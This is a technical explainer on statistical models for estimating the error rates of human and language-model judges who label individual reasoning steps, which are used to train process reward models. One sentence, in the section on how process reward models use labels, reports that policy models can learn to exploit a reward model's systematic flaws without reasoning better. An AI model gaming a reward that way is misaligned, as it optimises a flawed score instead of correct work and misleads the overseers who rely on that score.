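# Modelling unreliable step-level judges when scoring model reasoning

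## Step labels, judges and reward models

Large language models usually solve a problem by writing out their working step by step and giving the answer at the end. Since about 2022, researchers have had people, and increasingly other models, mark which steps are correct. They use these marks to measure how well a model reasons and as training data. A person or model that marks steps is called a *judge*, and all judges make mistakes. A *latent-variable rater model* is a statistical model that treats the true correctness of each step as a hidden quantity and estimates it together with the judges' error rates.

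Take the problem "If 2x + 10 = 4, what is x²?" and this solution:

1. Subtract 10 from both sides: 2x = −6.
2. Divide both sides by 2: x = 3.
3. Square: x² = 9.

Step 2 loses the minus sign in x = −3, but the final answer, 9, is still right because squaring removes the sign. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, so a program that compares 9 with the reference answer gives the solution full marks. A model trained on the outcome reward alone is therefore rewarded as much for this solution as for a sound one. A *step label* is a verdict on a single step, and a careful judge would label step 1 correct and step 2 wrong.

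Solutions like this are common on hard problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had mathematicians check solutions by open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school word problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Newer models also produce such solutions. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a genuine error.

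### What counts as a step, and as a wrong one

A step is a segment of a written solution that a judge marks as a unit. Researchers decide where each step begins. Many datasets split the text at blank lines, but Zheng and colleagues noticed that some models use far too many blank lines while others put several inferences in one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model add new ones at more sensible places. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, uses a similar reformatting. Yeadon and colleagues instead told the solving model to number its steps. The choice of method matters when estimating a judge's reliability. A paragraph with five claims has more chances to be wrong than a single line of algebra, so a judge's error rates on one kind of step may not carry over to the other.

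Researchers also disagree on what makes a step wrong. Yeadon and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it commits to a false claim, so they accept trying an approach and dropping it, or making a plausible claim without a proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter. Like olympiad graders, it gives no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solution has justified Y. The labelling guide in *VersaPRM* (2025) puts a step in its "bad" class if checking it would take extensive effort, so some of its bad steps may be true. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates fatal errors, which invalidate a proof, from recoverable ones, which a reviewer should mention but which need not invalidate it.

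### After the first error

In step 3 of the example, the solver correctly computes the square of 3 as 9 but has squared the wrong number, so it is unclear whether to label the step correct.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that later steps inherit an error, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined. They therefore label *prefixes* (the first step, the first two steps, and so on) instead of individual steps. Let z_t = 1 if the first t steps contain an error, and 0 otherwise. As t increases, z_t can rise from 0 to 1 but never fall back, so the position of the switch determines the whole sequence. In the example, the sequence is 0, 1, 1, and the switch is at step 2. This position is called the *first error*, the earliest wrong step in a solution, or "none" if there is no wrong step. A solution with T steps therefore has T + 1 possible labels,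 which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) numbers from 1 to T + 1, with T + 1 meaning no error.

Under the first-error convention, used in *ProcessBench*, a judge reports only the position of the first wrong step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also deletes every step after that one.

The other convention is to label every step, which forces a ruling on step 3, and the rulings differ:

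- Pandit and colleagues count any step that derives from a mistake as wrong, so step 3 is wrong.
- Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a separate category, the "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a false premise. Step 3 is a textbook case.
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), on reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar category, but a later step escapes it if it corrects the earlier error or does not lean on it.
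- *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) tells its judge to assess the claims in each step independently. The claim that x² = 9 is true, so step 3 would pass.

Three competent judges could thus label the same line "wrong", "accumulation error" and "correct" without any of them making a mistake. A rater model would treat their disagreement as unreliability, so the judges need to be answering the same question before anyone pools their verdicts. Labels on every step can be converted into a first-error label by taking the earliest "wrong", but the conversion cannot be reversed.

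### Where step labels come from

The oldest source of step labels is human annotators. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled every step before it correct and the rest incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. Their labellers saw the true final answer but no model solution, marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project stopped at the first negative. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. The team also favoured wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly, so only about 14% of the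 labelled solutions end correctly, which is unrepresentative of what a model produces in ordinary use. Harder material takes longer to label. *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of expert work for 1,860 steps, or at least 16 minutes a step.

*Monte Carlo labels* require no annotator. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure. Given the solution up to and including the step being labelled, a model (the "completer") writes N continuations. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one reaches it and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used N = 8.

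At step 2, a continuation from "x = 3" will nearly always square the 3 and get 9, so the wrong step earns a label close to 1. A correct step gets a label of 0 when the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer and all eight continuations fail. Hard labels are lenient as well. If a continuation from a wrong step recovers only one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, about 57%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, conclude that the procedure measures a step's prospects of future success rather than whether the step is correct. It needs few resources, though, and is still in use. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to writing software tests, with a threshold on each step's relative progress.

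The third source is a model judge, a general language model prompted to check the steps. Zhang and colleagues used one to check about 860,000 solutions, far more than any team of experts could read. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to split solutions into steps and label them. The model sees only solutions that reached the correct answer, where outcome rewards can't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. The contents of the prompt matter a lot. A judge that is given the answer can check the conclusion and skim the argument, and Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the answer helped judges catch errors in correct-answer solutions.

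### What a process reward model does with the labels

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model that learns from step labels to score each step of a new solution. Usually the score is a number r between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a step labelled correct and y = 0 for one labelled wrong, training minimises the sum over steps of

−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ],

which pushes r up on steps labelled correct and down on the others. The formula has no term for the truth. If the labels are wrong in some regular way, the PRM learns the regularity. Its counterpart, the outcome reward model, learns from final-answer correctness and scores whole solutions.

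A PRM can rank candidate solutions. The *policy model*, the model whose reasoning is being judged, writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them all, and the top one becomes the answer. This requires a single score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are taken at face value. Wang and colleagues took the lowest score. Suppose the three steps of the example score 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90. The product is about 0.09 and the minimum is 0.10, so the solution ranks low under either rule. The two rules differ more on long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 each have a minimum of 0.95 but a product of only 0.36. With the product rule, Lightman and colleagues' best PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of their test problems, more than either an outcome reward model or a majority vote. A PRM can also rank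 unfinished solutions, so that a search continues only from the most promising ones.

The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the policy model writes solutions, receives rewards and is updated to increase them. A PRM can give a reward after every step, whereas an outcome reward comes only at the end. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with step rewards, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with an outcome reward model. The advantage doesn't always appear. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find it less clear in reinforcement learning than in ranking, and suspect that noisy step rewards are the cause.

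A mistaken score also does more harm in training than in ranking, where it can lead to the wrong choice among N candidates for one problem. In reinforcement learning, the policy model will write more of whatever the PRM overrates, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can learn to exploit a PRM's systematic flaws without reasoning any better.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge looks at 100 steps, of which 20 are in fact wrong.

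| | Step is wrong | Step is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 14 (caught) | 8 (false alarms) |
| Judge accepts it | 6 (missed) | 72 (rightly accepted) |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, here 14/20 = 0.70. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct steps that it flags, here 8/80 = 0.10. *Youden's index* J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.60. A perfect judge has J = 1. At J = 0, the judge flags wrong and correct steps equally often, so its flags carry no information. Below 0, it flags correct steps more often than wrong ones, so reversing its labels would improve them.

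Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for J. The judge in the table is right on 86 steps of 100, but a judge that accepted every step without reading it would be right on 80 and have a J of 0. Pandit and colleagues report that weaker models do mark nearly every step as correct. Many papers give *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on wrong steps and on correct ones. It equals (1 + J)/2, so it carries the same information as J.

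In medicine, a positive test means that something is wrong with the patient. Papers on reward models usually call an accepted step or solution positive, so a "false positive" is an accepted mistake. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the term for an incorrect solution that earns a reward, and Lightman and colleagues use it for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, like the one about x². In these papers the detection rate is called the true negative rate. Yeadon and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues, keep to the medical usage, where a false positive is a false alarm. J is the same under both conventions. If acceptance is positive, the true positive rate is 1 minus the false-alarm rate and the false positive rate is 1 minus the detection rate, so their difference is still the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

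### Several verdicts and no answer key

Filling in the table required knowing which 20 steps were wrong, and in practice nobody knows this. If two of three judges accept step 2 and the third flags it, whether to side with the majority depends on how often each judge misses errors and raises false alarms, and on whether the two who agree tend to make the same mistakes. Measuring any of this directly requires trusted labels, but an expert needs at least 16 minutes to label each step, so only a small trusted sample, called an *anchor set*, will ever be available. Final answers are of limited help. They could not expose the error in step 2, and most problems in *Hard2Verify* are open-ended and have no short answer to check. Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 faulty ones among the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

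So we have to estimate the judges' reliability from the same verdicts that may be wrong. The policy model will train on whatever label step 2 receives.

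## Theory: estimating judges' error rates without an answer key

In medical statistics, the same problem arises when several doctors examine the same patients and disagree, and no definitive test exists to settle who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without such a test. They studied five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Their model applies directly to step labels, with steps in place of patients and judges in place of doctors.

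### The Dawid-Skene model

Let w_i be 1 if step i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Nobody observes w_i. The data are the verdicts: v_ij is 1 if judge j flags step i and 0 if judge j accepts it. The model makes three assumptions:

- A share p of all steps is wrong. This is the *base rate*.
- Each judge has a fixed *confusion matrix*, a table giving the probability of each verdict for each state of the truth. With two possible verdicts, the table for judge j comes down to two numbers, the detection rate d_j and the false-alarm rate f_j.
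- The verdicts are *conditionally independent*. Once the truth about a step is fixed, one judge's verdict carries no information about another's. Judges may still agree often, but only because they react to the same truth.

With K possible labels instead of two, each judge's confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters (*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, 2013). PRM800K uses three labels, so each judge requires six parameters.

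Under these assumptions, the probability of a set of verdicts is a product. For each step, define

W_i = p × ∏_j (d_j if judge j flags the step, 1 − d_j if not)

R_i = (1 − p) × ∏_j (f_j if judge j flags the step, 1 − f_j if not)

W_i is the probability that the step is wrong and receives exactly these verdicts, and R_i is the probability that it is correct and receives them. Since the truth is hidden, the likelihood of the whole dataset adds the two cases for each step and multiplies over steps:

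L = ∏_i (W_i + R_i)

The probability that step i is wrong, given its verdicts, is q_i = W_i / (W_i + R_i).

### One good judge against two weak ones

Suppose that 20% of steps are wrong. Judge A has a detection rate of 0.9, judges B and C have 0.4, and all three have a false-alarm rate of 0.05. A flags a step, and B and C accept it. The majority verdict is "correct". The model gives

W = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0648

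R = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0361

so the probability that the step is wrong is 0.0648 / 0.1009 = 0.64. B and C miss 60% of errors, so their acceptance is weak evidence, while A seldom flags a correct step. The table shows what to expect from these judges on 10,000 steps.

| Who flags the step | Steps | Of these, wrong | Probability wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 289 | 288 | 0.997 |
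| A and one of B, C | 902 | 864 | 0.96 |
| A only | 1,009 | 648 | 0.64 |
| B and C only | 51 | 32 | 0.63 |
| One of B, C only | 818 | 96 | 0.12 |
| Nobody | 6,931 | 72 | 0.01 |

If we call a step wrong whenever the model puts its probability of being wrong above one half, we disagree with the majority vote only when A flags the step and B and C do not. This reduces the share of misclassified steps from 8.7% to 5.9%. Using A alone would misclassify 6.0%, so adding B and C by majority vote is worse than ignoring them, and even the best use of their verdicts barely improves on A.

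The model's verdict is also a vote, but a weighted one, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, show. Changing judge j's verdict from "accept" to "flag" adds

ln [ d_j (1 − f_j) / ((1 − d_j) f_j) ]

to the log-odds that the step is wrong. This is 5.14 for A and 2.54 for each of B and C, so A's vote just outweighs the other two together.

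### Expectation-maximisation

In practice, we don't know the judges' error rates as we did in the example. If we knew which steps were wrong, we could estimate those rates by counting each judge's hits and false alarms. We could also compute how likely each step is to be wrong if we knew the error rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess about which steps are wrong, usually the majority verdict, and alternates between these two calculations.

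1. *Maximisation step.* Treat q_i as the fraction of step i that is wrong, and count. The base rate p is the average of the q_i. The detection rate is d_j = Σ_i q_i v_ij / Σ_i q_i. The false-alarm rate is f_j = Σ_i (1 − q_i) v_ij / Σ_i (1 − q_i).
2. *Expectation step.* With these rates, recompute q_i = W_i / (W_i + R_i) for every step.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when the numbers barely change.

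The majority vote marks 1,242 of the 10,000 steps in the table as wrong, although 2,000 are. The first maximisation step therefore overestimates the detection rate of B and C, at 0.64, because it counts only errors that at least two judges caught. It also treats A's lone flags as mistakes, which puts A's false-alarm rate at 0.12. With these rates, a step that only A flags has an estimated 0.15 probability of being wrong. By the fifth round, the estimated detection rate of B and C has fallen to 0.50 and this probability has risen to 0.31. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and if the rounds continue, the estimated rates settle at their true values and the probability at 0.64.

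Parisi and colleagues point out that EM can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, and that starting from a poor majority vote is risky. In *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) observe that EM fails completely with a single label per step, because the starting guess is then the label itself, so every judge looks perfect and later rounds change nothing. They instead train a model on the noisy labels and use its predictions as the provisional truth. They also report that practitioners often complain that EM gains little over a majority vote with the usual three to five labels per item.

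Implementations of the algorithm differ in ways that affect the result. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining language models' verdicts, gives a version without a base rate, which in effect assumes that half of all items belong to each class. In the three-judge example, this assumption would raise the probability from 0.64 to 0.88.

### Why agreement reveals accuracy

EM finds estimates, but it doesn't explain how verdicts alone can contain the answer. The explanation lies in how often the judges agree.

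Judge j flags a share μ_j = f_j + pJ_j of all steps, where J_j = d_j − f_j is Youden's index. On a step with truth w, the judge flags with probability f_j + wJ_j. The expected deviation from the judge's own average is therefore J_j(w − p). Given the truth, the verdicts of A and B are independent, so the expected product of their deviations is J_A J_B (w − p)². Averaged over all steps, (w − p)² equals p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two judges' verdicts is

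cov(A, B) = p(1 − p) J_A J_B

Parisi and colleagues prove the equivalent formula for verdicts coded as +1 and −1. Two informative judges agree more often than they would by chance given their flag rates, and this excess grows as the judges improve. A judge that guesses has J = 0, so its verdicts have zero covariance with any other judge's.

A single covariance can't separate J_A from J_B. With a third judge there are three covariances, and B and C cancel out of the ratio

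cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) / cov(B, C) = p(1 − p) J_A²

In the table, A and B both flag 740 of the 10,000 steps. A flags 22% of steps and B flags 12%, so by chance alone they would both flag 264. Their covariance is 0.0740 − 0.0264 = 0.0476. A and C have the same covariance, and B and C have a covariance of 0.0196. The ratio for A is 0.1156, or 0.34², and the matching ratio for B is 0.14². Without using any true labels, we therefore find that A's Youden index is 0.34 / 0.14, or about 2.4, times B's.

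To get absolute values, we also need the base rate. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, obtain it from the average product of all three judges' deviations, which by the same argument is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) J_A J_B J_C. In the example this is 0.009996. Dividing by 0.34 × 0.14 × 0.14 removes the J terms and leaves

(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 1.5

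which gives p = 0.2. Then J_A = 0.34 / 0.4 = 0.85. A's false-alarm rate is μ_A − pJ_A = 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05 and A's detection rate is 0.90. The same steps give 0.05 and 0.40 for B and C. The pattern of agreement was enough to recover all seven unknowns.

### When the method works

The derivation needs at least three judges. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, reach the same minimum by counting unknowns. With m judges there are 2m + 1 unknowns (two rates per judge and the base rate), and the frequencies of the possible verdict patterns give 2^m − 1 independent numbers. With two judges there are five unknowns but only three numbers, and with three there are seven of each. With four there are nine unknowns and fifteen numbers, so the six extra numbers can be used to test whether the model fits. Three judges allow no such test, so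 the estimates can look reasonable even when the judges violate the independence assumption.

The judges must also be informative. If B guesses, both covariances involving B are zero and only cov(A, C) is left. Weak judges cause a milder version of this problem, because the formula for A divides by the covariance of B and C, which is small when they are weak. By Parisi and colleagues' variance formula, an estimate of that covariance of 0.0196 from 100 steps would have a standard error of about 0.015, making it nearly useless. With 10,000 steps, the standard error is 0.0015. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items.

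Even unlimited data leave one ambiguity, because swapping the names of the two hidden states doesn't change the likelihood. The swap replaces p with 1 − p and exchanges every judge's detection and false-alarm rates. The verdicts in the table would fit equally well if 80% of steps were wrong and A flagged 5% of the wrong steps and 90% of the correct ones. Jaffe and colleagues rule this out by assuming that more than half of the judges are better than chance. An anchor set can also resolve the ambiguity.

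In Walter and Irwig's main worked case, three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lung. If the majority opinion counts as the truth, the readers miss 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The model's estimates are 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Using the majority opinion understates the readers' error rates for the same reason that it understated those of B and C. Walter and Irwig add that the results would also be consistent with correlated errors between the first and third readers. With only three readers, the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

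*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses a version of EM to combine the labels of two language models that classified code comments. It starts from error rates estimated on 400 human-labelled items and uses a prior that favours accurate judges. The result depends heavily on both, because with two judges, many combinations of error rates fit the verdicts equally well.

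### Hard steps and strict judges

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a judge is equally likely to catch every wrong step. Real errors range from a dropped minus sign to a subtle gap in a proof, and such differences in difficulty violate conditional independence, according to a 2021 tutorial at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Suppose two judges each catch 95% of easy errors and 45% of hard ones, and half of the errors are easy. Each catches 70% overall. If their detections were independent, 49% of errors would be caught by both. The actual figure is 55%, because both judges tend to catch the easy errors. The model has no term for difficulty, so this extra agreement will distort its estimates of the judges' accuracy.

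Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), add the missing term in a model they call GLAD. Judge i has an ability α_i, item j has an "easiness" β_j > 0, and the log-odds that the judge labels the item correctly are their product:

ln [ P(correct) / P(incorrect) ] = α_i β_j

A judge with ability α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, and 55% of the time on a hard one with β = 0.1. A judge with α = 0 guesses, and one with a negative α tends to give the opposite of the truth, so the model reverses that judge's labels. EM estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the true labels together. In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of them, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. In another test, 20 online workers sorted 160 photographs into genuine and social smiles. GLAD's labels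 matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for the majority vote, a difference of ten photographs.

GLAD suits step labels less well than smile labels. It gives each judge a single ability, α, for both wrong and correct steps. No single α can describe Judge B in the example, which is right on 40% of wrong steps and 95% of correct ones. Many weak model judges have this profile because they accept almost everything. Difficulty in GLAD also can't push a competent judge's accuracy below 50%, but a well-disguised error can lead most competent judges to accept the step.

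Another approach makes reliability depend on the content of the item. In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to predict from a text how likely each annotator is to label it correctly. A judge who is strong on algebra and weak on geometry would then have a high estimated reliability on algebra steps and a low one on geometry steps, instead of one average for both. The model has so many parameters that Li and colleagues first train it on labels from a simpler method, such as majority voting or Dawid-Skene.

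GLAD belongs to a larger family, *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to score exams. In its simplest member, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Exam boards also need to allow for strict and lenient examiners, and for that they use the *many-facet Rasch model*. For an examiner j who rates a piece of work n on criterion i, it compares each rating k with the one just below it:

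ln [ P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1) ] = θ_n − δ_i − s_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the quality of the work, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, s_j is the examiner's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to rating k. All four are on one scale, in units of log-odds called logits. For a judge who only accepts or flags steps, the formula reduces to

ln [ P(accept) / P(flag) ] = θ_n − s_j

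once the fixed terms are absorbed into θ_n. If a judge accepts a certain step 88% of the time, a judge who is one logit more severe accepts it 73% of the time.

Severity is different from accuracy. A more severe judge flags more steps, both correct and wrong, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate both rise. Unlike Dawid and Skene's, the hidden variable here is a continuous quality, so someone must choose a cut-off to turn it into "correct" or "wrong".

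### How severe model judges are, and how well the model fits

In 2026, several researchers fitted many-facet Rasch models to ratings that language models gave to essays, social media comments and summaries. Their figures show what kinds of rater effect to look for in step judges, but can't be used as estimates of step judges' error rates because the researchers didn't study steps of mathematical reasoning.

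Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so choosing a judge by correlation would not reveal these differences in severity. On a set of English essays with two trained human raters each, the humans' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale and the models' by 15% to 33%.

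Severity also changed when a provider updated a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A confusion matrix estimated for one version of a judge may therefore be wrong for the next. Asking the same judge several times made its scores more stable but no more accurate. Correcting each judge's average offset with 100 human-scored essays cut the typical error from 191 points to 160, and ten essays cut it to 167. Most of the error varied from essay to essay, so subtracting a constant could not remove it.

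Sunkavalli's ratings did not fit the Rasch model well. *Infit*, a standard measure of fit, compares the actual deviations from the model's predictions with the expected ones, and should be near 1. Here it ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the ratings were more predictable than they would be if the model were correct. Sunkavalli attributes this to dependence between scores and calls the fitted model a "descriptive projection". The severity results don't depend on the model, because simple averages put the judges in the same order.

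*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a scale of hate speech that human ratings had already fixed. All nine attributed hateful features to comments more readily than the median human did. One severity value per model was not enough to describe them, since 30 of the 90 combinations of model and survey question needed a statistically significant correction. The models were too quick to apply the overall label "hate speech" and generally too slow to report dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide. On those three questions the thresholds τ_k were also out of order, so the rating categories did not work as a scale. The models still agreed closely with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the violence question (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

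A statistical model can fit judges' ratings well and still give quality estimates that disagree with those from human ratings. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight human raters and another to 17 open-weight language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Both groups rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Both Rasch models fitted acceptably by the usual diagnostics, and the language models separated good summaries from bad ones more consistently than the humans did, with a reliability of 0.948 compared with 0.859. But the correlation between the two sets of quality estimates was only 0.372. Cong and colleagues also measured difficulty by how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion strayed from the fitted model, and the correlation between the groups on this measure was 0.145. With only the three expert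 humans and the seven largest language models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the rank correlation for difficulty stayed low, at 0.092.

### What the hidden variable stands for

The language models in that study consistently measured something only loosely related to what the humans measured. The same can happen in any latent-variable rater model. In the Dawid-Skene model, w_i is whichever two-valued property best explains the correlations among the verdicts, and nothing in the likelihood requires that property to be correctness. We call it "wrong" because we asked the judges to look for wrong steps, and we assume they mostly did.

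Suppose instead that judges A, B and C flag steps that skip some of the working, and flag wrong steps more often only because those steps skip working more often. The counts in the table could be the same, in which case the estimates would be too, but 0.64 would now be the probability that the step skips working.

The resulting error is easy to calculate. Let a share g₁ of wrong steps and a share g₀ of correct steps skip working. Judge j then flags a share f_j + J_j g₁ of the wrong steps and f_j + J_j g₀ of the correct ones, so the judge's real Youden index is

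J_j × (g₁ − g₀)

With g₁ = 0.7 and g₀ = 0.1, A's index falls from 0.85 to 0.51 and B's from 0.35 to 0.21. The ranking of the judges stays the same, but the model overstates all their indices by the same factor. Adding more steps, or more judges who respond to the same property, won't reveal this. Labelling conventions can have a similar effect, because the hidden variable will follow whichever convention most judges use for the steps after an error.

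Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation*, build this limitation into the definition of their model. Their judges choose between two candidate answers, A and B, and the data are the probabilities p_ijc that judge j gives to answer A on item i. The index c marks the conditions, for example whether the two answers appeared in swapped order. The model is

ln [ p_ijc / (1 − p_ijc) ] = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

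In this formula, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to the item, b_j is that judge's general leaning towards answer A, δ_c is the effect of the condition on all judges, and κ_jc is its additional effect on judge j. They describe the hidden variable q_i as the panel's "consensus preference", and explicitly not as correctness, because language models with overlapping training data and similar preference training may agree on the same wrong answer.

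Such agreement on wrong answers was common in Ba and colleagues' data. Across five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 models, the majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. They then tested how well various scores, including the uncertainty of the Dawid-Skene estimate, could identify the errors without any labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with definite answers, the majority was wrong on 23% of all items and on 9.3% of the half with the least uncertain Dawid-Skene estimates. Their own score also takes into account how much the judges' answers shift when the conditions change, and the majority was wrong on 6.2% of the half it rated safest. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness, but weaker evidence than the Dawid-Skene probabilities suggest. Changing the conditions exposes judgments that depend on presentation, but a panel that confidently gives the same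 wrong answer under every condition will still look safe.

An anchor set, a sample of steps labelled by experts, can measure the remaining gap. For the judges who respond to skipped working, if experts labelled 200 steps, of which about 40 would be wrong, they would estimate A's Youden index at about 0.51, with a standard error of 0.08. That is far enough from 0.85 to expose the problem. The labelling would take about 53 hours of expert time at the *Hard2Verify* rate of 16 minutes per step.

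## Theory: locating the first error in a chain of steps

The Dawid-Skene model treats every step as a separate item. This suited the anaesthetists, because one patient's fitness for surgery does not affect the next patient's. But steps in a solution depend on each other. Once step 2 of the earlier example gives x = 3 instead of x = −3, every later step that uses x starts from the wrong value.

The order also affects the judges, who read the steps in sequence. A judge that has accepted x = 3 is unlikely to flag step 3 for squaring it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on wrong solutions to grade-school problems. GPT-4o correctly classified 48% of the steps that contained a new mistake, but only 13% of those that, like step 3, had inherited one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 61% and 12%. GPT-4o's rate for inherited mistakes rose to 45% when it first listed the earlier steps that each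 step relied on, and a program then marked any otherwise sound step that relied on a wrong one as an inherited mistake.

### The position of the first error as the hidden truth

A rater model can replace the separate truth values of T steps with one hidden number F, the position of the first error (T + 1 if there is none). Suppose each step has probability h of being wrong if all earlier steps are correct. Then P(F = t) = h(1 − h)^(t−1) for each step t, and the whole solution is correct with probability (1 − h)^T.

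The judge reads from the top and reports the first step it flags. Three rates describe its behaviour: f for flagging a correct step, d for flagging the first error, and a for flagging each step after an error it has missed. The probability that it reports step M is

- (1 − f)^(M−1) × f, if M comes before the first error
- (1 − f)^(F−1) × d, if M is the first error
- (1 − f)^(F−1) × (1 − d) × (1 − a)^(M−F−1) × a, if M comes after it.

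Suppose a solution has four steps and the judge reports step 3. We use the made-up rates h = 0.1, f = 0.05, d = 0.6 and a = 0.3.

| First error | Probability beforehand | Chance of the report "step 3" | Probability after one report | After two such reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.100 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.084 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Step 2 | 0.090 | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.114 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
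| Step 3 | 0.081 | 0.95² × 0.6 = 0.542 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Step 4 | 0.073 | 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.656 | 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The probability that the judge named the right step is 0.46. The probability that the solution has no error is 0.31, and the probability that the error came in step 1 or 2 but the judge did not flag it until step 3 is 0.20. Treating the steps as separate items, with the same d and f and a base rate of 0.1, would give probabilities of 0.57 for an error in step 3 and 0.09 for an error in step 1 or 2.

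The last column adds a second judge with the same rates, whose report is independent of the first judge's given F. The second judge also reports step 3, which raises the probability that the first error is at step 3 to 0.88.

Suppose the second judge reports step 2 instead. A vote would be tied, but the model gives step 2 a probability of 0.56 and step 3 only 0.20. An error in step 2 explains both reports, because a judge that missed it could well flag step 3. If the first error is in step 3, the judge that reported step 2 raised a false alarm.

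When the rates are unknown, EM can estimate them as before, with T + 1 possible states for each solution instead of two for each step. Assuming that judges read in order reduces the number of parameters per judge to three. A full confusion matrix for four-step solutions, which have five possible labels, has 20.

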